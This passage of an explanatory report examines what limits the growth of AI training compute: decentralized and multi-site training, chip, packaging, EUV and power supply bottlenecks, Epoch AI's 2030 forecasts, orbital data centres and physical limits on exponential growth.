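| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, but perhaps more slowly than the researchers' fitted curves suggest. By those curves, training across four sites should beat data parallelism above about 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still 0.3% behind. Closing that gap would take about 6% more compute, by the same curves.

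The penalty grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one site for the same result. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites gives six times as much, but nobody has tested anything close to that number. *SPICE* (2026), a newer method, reduces the penalty by having each site exchange a smaller subset of parameters with more of the other sites.

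Google's results are better than those of Charles and colleagues. With eight learners, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched ordinary training on tests of text and images. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) gives average scores of 64.1% and 64.4%. Part of the improvement may come from a better way of merging the models, but test scores are also noisier than the loss and can hide small differences. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that most earlier studies compared only the loss and reported little about how well models performed after later stages of training.

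In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size grew as model size to the power of roughly 0.5 with DiLoCo, compared with 0.28 with data parallelism. If that continues in very large runs, DiLoCo would also raise the latency wall.

### The largest models trained at a distance

Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that using it to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

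Volunteers and small companies have nonetheless trained sizeable models over the internet by sending far less data. The largest, *Covenant-72B* (2026), has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained on eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and compressed its results more than 146-fold before sending them. Participants could join and leave during the run, and the model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar scale.

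The run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI found that compute for such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. It thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to stop these projects soon, but that they won't gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Google's tests are closer to what a large company would do. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional methods. Douillard reports that, in simulation, training across eight data centres required 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for data parallelism.

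### Dedicated fibre between sites

Large companies can also lay enough fibre to keep using ordinary data parallelism. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. Microsoft's cloud chief, quoted in *multicluster training*, says its network for AI sites carries up to 400 terabits per second (Tb/s).

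If all of that capacity were available between two sites, they could exchange 16-bit gradients for a model with 2 trillion parameters in 0.08 seconds. The distance would add about 6 milliseconds each way. An update on Meta's cluster takes 20 seconds, so the exchange would hardly slow such a run. DiLoCo is therefore most useful where companies don't have dedicated fibre or want to isolate failures.

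Smaller companies are building similar links. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes one that carries 136 Tb/s over 83 km, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Nearly all of that delay is the time light takes to travel through the fibre.

Several developers have already split training runs in this way. OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart.

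### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI examined whether developers could train one model across 23 sites in the eastern US, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The sites would have more than 10 GW in total and be linked in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. A 100-day run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. It would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's training.

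With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradients at 6,000 Tb/s takes about another 190 milliseconds. The total delay of about 220 milliseconds per update would add less than 5% to the training time, even if the chips sat idle. Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

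The calculation depends heavily on the batch size, which is about ten times the largest developers are known to have used. With 100 million tokens per batch, an update would take only 0.43 seconds, and the same exchange could lengthen training by up to 50%. More fibre could reduce the delay towards the 24 milliseconds that light takes to travel the distance, or developers could use DiLoCo to exchange results less often. The links would also need 15 times the capacity that Microsoft states for its whole network, though they would use existing technology.

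### Whether developers need several sites

Mark Russinovich, Microsoft's chief technology officer for Azure, says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." But Microsoft was promoting its own network, and one site can still hold a very large run. Lee of Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time GPT-4 took to train. That is about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

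Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Long links add parts that can fail, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that might need much more communication. Several smaller sites, though, can use spare capacity on different parts of the grid, and a utility takes less risk with each one.

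Epoch AI and EPRI project that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Developers would need two to seven sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, at its planned 2.3 GW, to run them. Google has already trained models across eight separate learners, but only models of up to 9 billion parameters.

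## Factories, build times and the line between economic and technical limits

Seven sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would hold about 73 million H100 equivalents in 2030 if chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year. That is more than three times as many as chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Manufacturers would have to produce all those chips, along with the memory, turbines and transformers to go with them. Chip factories take time to build no matter how much money is available, so a chip shortage isn't only an economic limit, even though the highest bidders get served first.

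### Would unlimited money remove the limit?

One way to sort the hard cases is by how long each limit would last if someone offered unlimited money today. A high electricity price would stop being a limit at once, while a lack of factories would remain one for several years. The 60 millivolts that a transistor needs to cut its current tenfold at room temperature would be a permanent limit.

The answer also depends on who has the money. A single developer can outbid its rivals for chips and start a larger training run within months, but this doesn't increase the world's stock of chips. The table applies the test to total supply.

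| Limit | What money can do at once | Delay before supply grows |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers on an existing process | Convert older production lines | About 2 years in an existing factory, 3 to 5 in a new one |
| A new process node | Nothing | 5 to 7 years |
| Advanced packaging | Use other companies' spare capacity | A few years |
| HBM | Switch lines from ordinary DRAM | Probably similar to wafers |
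| EUV machines | Very little | 12 to 18 months for delivery, longer to expand ASML |
| Power plants, with their turbines and transformers | Use spare capacity | 2 to 3 years, up to 6 in the past |
| Skilled workers | Pay for overtime | Years of training |
| Speed of light, voltage needed to switch off | Nothing | Never |

Most of these limits fall between economic and technical, and how to treat them depends on the time horizon. A four-year delay is effectively a technical limit for anyone asking about 2030, but it hardly matters over twenty years.

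### Leading-edge wafers

C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told investors in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A factory begun in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Epoch AI estimates four to five years in total, including permits.

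A new process node takes even longer. In July, TSMC said that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. A node that a company started to develop today would therefore be ready between 2031 and 2033, so extra spending cannot add one by 2030.

TSMC has quicker ways to raise output on existing processes. It is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and moving work between factories. Some of its new factories also seem to take less time than Wei's rule allows. In October it announced another 3 nm factory in Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years away. This may be because companies often prepare land and buildings before they announce a project.

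华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a transcript of the October call, reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. Demand still exceeds supply, and TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, can't tell whether the gap will widen or narrow, according to 第一财经's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

Part of this shortage is economic. TSMC deliberately builds less than its customers ask for, even though it plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. Wei said in July that he believes each customer's forecast is honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because their chief executives all plan aggressively. TSMC might be less cautious if buyers paid for factories in advance, but they would still have to wait for the factories to be built.

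### Packaging and memory

Packaging also limits the supply of AI chips. In July, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that he welcomed competing packages from other companies. Market leaders rarely welcome competition, so his statement is more credible than an ordinary claim of strong demand. TSMC is running a pilot line for packages built on large panels and expects production "a couple of years later".

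HBM is harder to judge because its makers publish less about their build times, but prices show that it is scarce. Nvidia has reportedly cut the number of layers in planned memory stacks as costs rose, and Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin. At margins that high, buyers are paying for scarce capacity rather than the cost of production. Manufacturers can make more HBM by switching lines from ordinary DRAM, but this leaves less memory for phones and PCs. Increasing the supply of both requires new factories.

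### One supplier of EUV machines

All leading-edge factories depend on ASML's EUV machines. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). In October it said this would not meet demand in either year and that it was considering further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Customers want to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it described equipment supply as tight.

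A rough calculation shows how much this could slow AI compute. Rubin has 8.8 times the computing capacity of an H100 and uses two large dies instead of one, so its capacity per die is 4.4 times as high. Computing capacity per unit of silicon rose about 45% a year over the four years between the two chips. Sales of AI compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the silicon area that AI chips use must have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.45).

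If ASML's output grew by 30% every year, the number of machines in factories would eventually grow at the same rate. If AI's share of wafers stayed the same, AI compute sold would then multiply by 1.3 × 1.45 ≈ 1.9 each year. AI can also take wafers from phones and other products. In January, TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow at an annual rate in the mid to high 50s percent for five years, and Wei has since said growth will be stronger. If AI wafers grew at the rate forecast in January, compute sold would multiply by about 2.3 each year.

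Over four years, these rates multiply annual sales by 13 and 28, compared with 39 at today's pace. The estimate leaves out faster scanners and any further expansion by ASML, and revenue growth includes price increases. Still, the supply of machines seems more likely to slow growth before 2030 than to stop it.

With unlimited money, ASML and the makers of its mirrors and lasers could all expand, which would bring more EUV machines after a delay. Creating a second supplier would take much longer, because EUV lithography took decades to develop. The delay in using High-NA machines is partly TSMC's choice, as it now plans to adopt them in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

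### Power equipment and skilled workers

Epoch AI expects a very large power plant for data centres to take two to three years to build. The largest US plants have taken two to six years, but Epoch chose the low end because strong demand from AI might remove some of the usual obstacles. This estimate seems optimistic if many developers order at the same time, because turbine and transformer makers would first have to enlarge their own factories. Developers can shorten the wait by using several kinds of generator, while it is harder for chipmakers to find alternatives to EUV machines.

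The supply of workers is the least certain item in the table. Epoch's estimates leave out the time needed to train enough people for a large expansion of chipmaking. One company can hire experienced engineers from another, but that leaves the other short. TSMC puts its newest process in Taiwan first because production staff need to work closely with its researchers there. Having that experience concentrated in one place limits how fast a process can spread.

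Terafab, a chip-factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, may show whether money can replace experience. TSMC is discussing a partnership with the project and insists on running any shared factory itself. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that government money is "nice to have" but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more. TSMC benefits if potential competitors believe him, but its build times support his claim.

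### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if a developer paid for it.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
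| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For power, Epoch started from 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and projected about 30 GW in the US by 2030. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. For chips, Epoch's central estimate was 100 million H100 equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

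Most of the assumptions now look cautious.

| Assumption in 2024 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows 4-fold a year | About 5-fold since 2020 |
| Chips become 28% more efficient a year | About 40% |
| Developers train with 8-bit numbers by 2030 | Researchers already train large models mostly in 4 bits |
| Sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | Largest has 1.2 GW of IT power, and 2.3 GW is planned for 2028 |
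| About 30 GW for AI in the US by 2030 | About 30 GW worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Power limits growth first, then chips | Chips seem to be the tighter limit for now |

On today's figures, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need much less power than Epoch expected. Completing it in nine months at 40% utilisation would take about 11 million H100 equivalents, seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the run would need about 2.4 GW of IT power with late-2030 chips, close to the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin. Cooling would bring the total to about 3.3 GW.

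The chip estimate also looks attainable. Epoch assumed that one company could gather 10 to 40% of the available supply. For one company to have 100 million H100 equivalents, the world would therefore need 250 million to 1 billion. To reach that range from 20 million at the end of 2025, the global stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 a year until the end of 2030. The planned supply of wafers and machines could support roughly that growth.

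The predicted order of the limits has proved less accurate. In April, an analyst told TSMC that its customers all described wafers as their biggest constraint. TSMC has since sent teams to inspect the construction and power supply of US data centres, and reported in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it would also lose money if its chips sat in storage for lack of power. Grid operators in several countries have paused new connections, so power could become the tighter limit again once chip supply improves.

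### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI later argued that growth in compute was likely to slow because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Investing $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year between deciding on a project and using the result.

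Epoch estimated that OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Adding a year for each tenfold increase doesn't delay the date to 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so the delay would be 1.8 years and the date would be 2032 or 2033. The delays have to accumulate to reach 2035. Suppose a company expands 2.2-fold in each round and waits to see the results before paying for the next. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes about four months longer than the one before, the 67-fold increase takes a little over nine years and ends around 2035.

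The waiting is an economic choice. Epoch expects investors to proceed in steps because they don't know what returns to expect from such large sums. With unlimited money, a developer could order the next stage before finishing the current one. A constant delay would not slow growth, because a company that started twice as many factories every year would also finish twice as many every year. Only a lengthening delay would slow growth, which by Epoch's rule would fall from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year.

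Epoch raises several objections to its own argument. Investors might learn to predict returns before a model is in use, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could also pay for a much faster programme. The length of the delay is also uncertain. The article's best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but elsewhere it uses eight months and treats four as plausible. Apart from the estimate for new chip factories, its examples fit about eight months better.

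Another reply is that suppliers start expanding early, whereas the argument assumes that work on a factory begins only when a developer needs one. TSMC is already building nearly 20 factories, and chipmakers are trying to book EUV machines for 2030 without waiting for the results of the present round. Starting early removes part of the delay for projects due in the next few years, but less of it for a project ten times as large as anyone now expects.

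### How fast gigawatt sites have been built

Data centre construction has mostly been faster than the lead-time argument assumed. The article estimated that a very large site would take two to three years, but the biggest ones have since gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size normally took one to two years.

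Stargate Abilene has kept roughly to its schedule. Its developer, Crusoe, aimed for 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. The site's estimated IT power in November is 824 MW, or about 1.15 GW with cooling included. Meta's Hyperion may be well ahead of schedule. The lead-time article gave a date of late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 Epoch expected Hyperion to be among the largest sites in the second half of 2027. The later date may refer to a more complete campus.

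These times exclude finding a site, negotiating for power and ordering equipment with long delivery times, because Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that builders are clearing land or starting construction. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment isn't ready, so individual dates can be wrong by months.

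A data centre takes less time to build than a chip factory, even with a generous allowance for preparation. A developer could clear land in 2028 and open a site in 2030, but most of its chips would have to come from factories already under construction or started in the next year or so.

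## Whether growth can go on without end

Endless growth would run into limits that building more factories cannot remove. At the present pace, AI compute would reach those limits within a human lifetime, even though physics allows computers far larger than any that exist.

### Why exponential growth must stop

The argument starts with the energy of a single operation. An ordinary computer must release at least the Landauer limit as heat for every bit it erases, so a given amount of power supports only so many operations per second. The power within anyone's reach is also finite. Dividing that power by the least energy per operation gives a maximum rate of computing, and anything that keeps doubling reaches the maximum after

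time = doubling time × log₂(maximum / present level)

The exact maximum hardly matters, because the number of doublings needed to reach it grows only with its logarithm. If an estimate of the maximum were a thousand times too low, the true figure would allow only ten more doublings, or about eight years at ten months each.

The main objection to the first premise is reversible computing, which could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit. But reversible circuits save energy by running slowly, so doing the same work in the same time takes more of them, and the matter to build them is also finite.

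Leaving Earth would make more power available, but the speed of light would limit how quickly that power could grow. Even if a civilisation expanded at almost the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time. Anything that doubles at regular intervals would eventually outgrow that volume, though something that grows by an ever smaller percentage might not.

### How soon one site would reach each limit

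The table assumes that the largest site's IT power keeps doubling every ten months. It starts from 1.2 GW, Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 in data updated on 23 November 2026. Starting from the 1.04 GW for New Carlisle, which was first in Epoch AI's 6 November ranking, would make each date about two months later. The figure for New York State also comes from Epoch AI.

| Amount of power | Watts | Doublings | Years | Date |
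|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak electricity demand of New York State | 31 billion | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2030 |
| Average electricity use of the United States | 500 billion | 8.7 | 7.3 | 2034 |
| Humanity's primary energy use | 20 trillion | 14.0 | 11.7 | 2038 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 27.1 | 22.6 | 2049 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 58.1 | 48.5 | 2075 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | about 10³⁷ | 93 | 77 | 2104 |

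These dates test whether growth can continue indefinitely and are not a forecast. Nobody expects one site to use as much electricity in 2034 as the United States, and the sites planned for 2028 fall well short of the trend. The table shows that the trend has to break, probably within a decade and certainly within a few decades.

Distance also rules out the last row. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so no one could collect its starlight in 77 years. Distance would become a problem much earlier, because ten months after a site's power use reached the Sun's whole output, it would need a second Sun, and the nearest other star is more than four light years away.

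Slower growth would still reach a limit, but later. If a site's power use doubled every five years, it would take about 136 years to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. At 3% growth a year, it would take about 640 years.

More efficient chips also would not keep growth going for long. Colossus 2 can do about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. At the Landauer limit, all the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures per second. If each operation erased only one bit, far fewer than any real multiplier erases, the maximum would be 2 × 10¹⁶ times what Colossus 2 can do. A site that started at Colossus 2's capacity and doubled every seven months would reach that maximum in about 32 years.

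### How large a computer could be

In 2021 Veedrac argued that physical limits leave the potential size of AI systems effectively unbounded. His claim is about how large a working system could be, not how long growth can last.

Veedrac's example was a huge grid of wafer-scale processors, each exchanging data only with its neighbours. Tesla had just announced a computer of this kind, called Dojo, with 25 dies on each tile and 9 TB/s across each of the tile's four edges. If 120 tiles form a 12 × 10 grid, a cut across the middle crosses ten edges, so 90 TB/s can pass between the halves. A model's layers can sit on neighbouring tiles, so most data travels only a short distance however large the grid becomes. Even if an optical link added 10 microseconds at each of 1,000 layers, the total delay would be only 10 milliseconds.

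Veedrac estimated that $10 billion would buy about 100,000 wafer-scale processors. If each used about 23 kW, as a Cerebras system does, they would need 2.3 GW. That is almost exactly the planned IT power of Fairwater Wisconsin, so companies now expect to build at this scale in 2028, although with different chips. Tesla has since abandoned the Dojo chip.

For the upper end, Veedrac imagined two phones floating in space, each simulating one neuron and connected by a laser. He took the delay between neighbouring neurons to be 1/200 of a second. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, so the phones could be that far apart and still communicate as quickly as the neurons do. A computer would have to be roughly the size of the Moon before its internal delays became longer than those in a brain. Veedrac later accepted that neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second on average, which would allow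 an even larger machine.

The brain comparison is weaker support for training than for running a finished model. Light takes about 12 milliseconds to cross a machine as wide as the Moon, but a whole update at the latency wall takes only 3.6 milliseconds. A training run spread over such a machine would therefore have to combine its results less often than today's methods do.

Veedrac's claim is compatible with the argument against endless growth. About 49 trillion wafer-scale processors would fit in a square 1,500 km on each side, and they would use 1.1 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than six times the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is vastly more than any present site uses, but growth from 1.2 GW at the present pace would reach it in 30 doublings, or 25 years.

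### Data centres in orbit

Companies are now trying to move some AI computing into space, where a satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs neither land nor a grid connection. The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission cleared the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Boucher, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, 2026). They would orbit 500 to 1,002 km up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

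SpaceX's first design, AI1, would supply an average of about 120 kW for computing, and the company aims to begin launching in 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). A million of these satellites would have 120 GW, about 100 times as much as Colossus 2. At the single-site growth rate, an increase of that size would take five and a half years.

SpaceX's licence requires one working satellite by November 2033 and all one million by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). Amazon and other critics told the regulator that the project could take centuries. SpaceX has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit after seven years of launches, and at that pace a million would take more than 600 years. SpaceX is relying on its much larger Starship rocket, which is still in development.

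Other companies have smaller plans. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites carrying TPUs in tight formation, so that short laser links could join them into one cluster. The American startup Starcloud has raised $250 million to run trained models in orbit. But in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, Dina (2026) expects the company to struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

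Very little of this has flown. Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a tiny language model. Inquisitr reports that Google launched a Suncatcher satellite in October 2026, but its AI-assisted story gives no details, so the claim is uncertain. SpaceX has not launched any Starmind satellites. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Nvidia, working with SpaceX, has redesigned its Vera Rubin platform for space, which suggests that both companies are serious about the plan.

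### Radiating a megawatt into space

Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate its heat as infrared light. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of radiator gives off

heat = e × f × σ × T⁴

where e is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect black one), f allows for other objects blocking the radiator's view of empty space, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, uses an emissivity of 0.9, a view factor of 0.85 and a temperature of 350 kelvin, or 77 °C:

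0.9 × 0.85 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴ ≈ 651 watts per square metre

One megawatt therefore needs about 1,540 m² of radiator. The area depends strongly on temperature, because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A radiator at 45 °C, the temperature of the liquid that enters Nvidia's Rubin racks, would need 2,250 m², while one at 112 °C would need only 1,050 m². But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

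A real radiator also absorbs heat from the Sun, Earth and the satellite itself, and must remove heat from pumps and other equipment. Including these, Turyshev estimates that each megawatt of computing needs 2,500 m² of radiator, a square 50 metres on a side. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a smaller design that removes 2 kW with a 2 × 3 metre panel. This is equivalent to 3,000 m² per megawatt, fairly close to Turyshev's estimate.

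The solar panels would be larger than the radiators, at about 5,600 m² per megawatt. By these figures, a 120 kW satellite needs about 300 m² of radiator and 680 m² of solar panels. SpaceX's satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long, which leaves room for both.

Heat is a serious engineering problem for computing in orbit but not a fundamental obstacle. All of a satellite's heat comes from sunlight on its panels, and a thin black panel in full sunlight settles at about 58 °C if both sides can radiate. It stays at that temperature even if chips inside it use the electricity it generates, because that electricity ends up as heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite roughly like this, with the chips between the solar cells and the radiator.

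Liquid-cooled designs can fail in more ways. Small meteoroids and debris can puncture a radiator. The risk grows with the radiator's area, so engineers have to divide a large one into sections that they can shut off separately. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) adds that satellites passing in and out of Earth's shadow heat up and cool down repeatedly, so their software would have to schedule work around the temperature.

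Mass is the bigger obstacle to building on SpaceX's scale. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kg, a million 120 kW satellites would weigh 4.8 million tonnes. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, putting them in orbit would take 48,000 launches, or about ten a day until 2040, not counting replacements. Turyshev also finds that, to compete with data centres on the ground, building and launching the satellites would have to cost several times less than a Falcon 9 launch alone does today. That requirement matters a great deal to investors, but it wouldn't apply if money were no obstacle.

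Low orbits add almost nothing to the ultimate limit. Satellites filling every orbit up to 1,002 km could catch only a third more sunlight than Earth does, enough for about four more months of growth at the present pace, and they would block the sunlight that now reaches Earth. Satellites around the Sun could in principle catch its whole output, about two billion times as much as reaches Earth, but that would extend the trend by only 26 years.

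### Waste heat on Earth

Computers on Earth would reach a climate limit long before they used as much power as the planet gets from the Sun. Almost all the electricity they use becomes heat, which warms the planet even if the power plants release no carbon dioxide. Humanity's 20 trillion watts now add only about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with about 2.3 watts per square metre trapped by the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air.

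To match that 2.3 watts per square metre, waste heat would have to reach about 1,200 trillion watts, 60 times humanity's present energy use. A single site on the ten-month doubling trend would reach that level in under 17 years. If waste heat ever equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs, the planet would have to warm by roughly 50 °C to radiate it all away, even without feedbacks that amplified the warming.

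How much heat computing adds to the Earth depends on the source of its power. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay stored. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they can never supply more energy than the sunlight that falls on them. Computers in orbit avoid heating the Earth in this way because they radiate their heat into space and send only their results down. In the very long run, this is a stronger reason to put computers in space than the shortage of grid connections.

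### Limits on any possible computer

Physicists have also worked out limits that don't depend on any particular technology. In 2000 Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could possibly run. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinct state to another, and the maximum rate is proportional to its energy. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" converts its entire mass to energy, E = mc², and uses all of that energy for computing:

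2E / πħ = 2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Colossus 2 would need about 97 doublings to match this. At one every seven months, that takes 57 years.

Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Its contents would be hundreds of millions of degrees hot, and he compared its workings to a thermonuclear explosion. His result shows that matter could in principle compute vastly faster than any chip, but not that anyone could control it while it did. In practice, the limits of silicon and power supply come much sooner.

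In 2004 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman asked how much computing anyone could ever do if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach, so any civilisation could gather only a finite amount of energy. They calculated that it could ever process at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and that computing power doubling at the traditional pace of Moore's law would reach this limit in about 600 years. Counting each operation as one bit, a single site that started with the capacity of Colossus 2 and doubled it every seven months would reach the limit in under 180 years.

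Krauss and Starkman's limit rules out more than endless exponential growth. If the total amount of future computing is finite, even a constant rate can't last forever, let alone a slowly rising one. But the limit depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, and recent surveys of galaxies have found hints that the acceleration may be weakening. If the acceleration stopped, the limit would no longer hold, but the speed of light would still rule out endless exponential growth.
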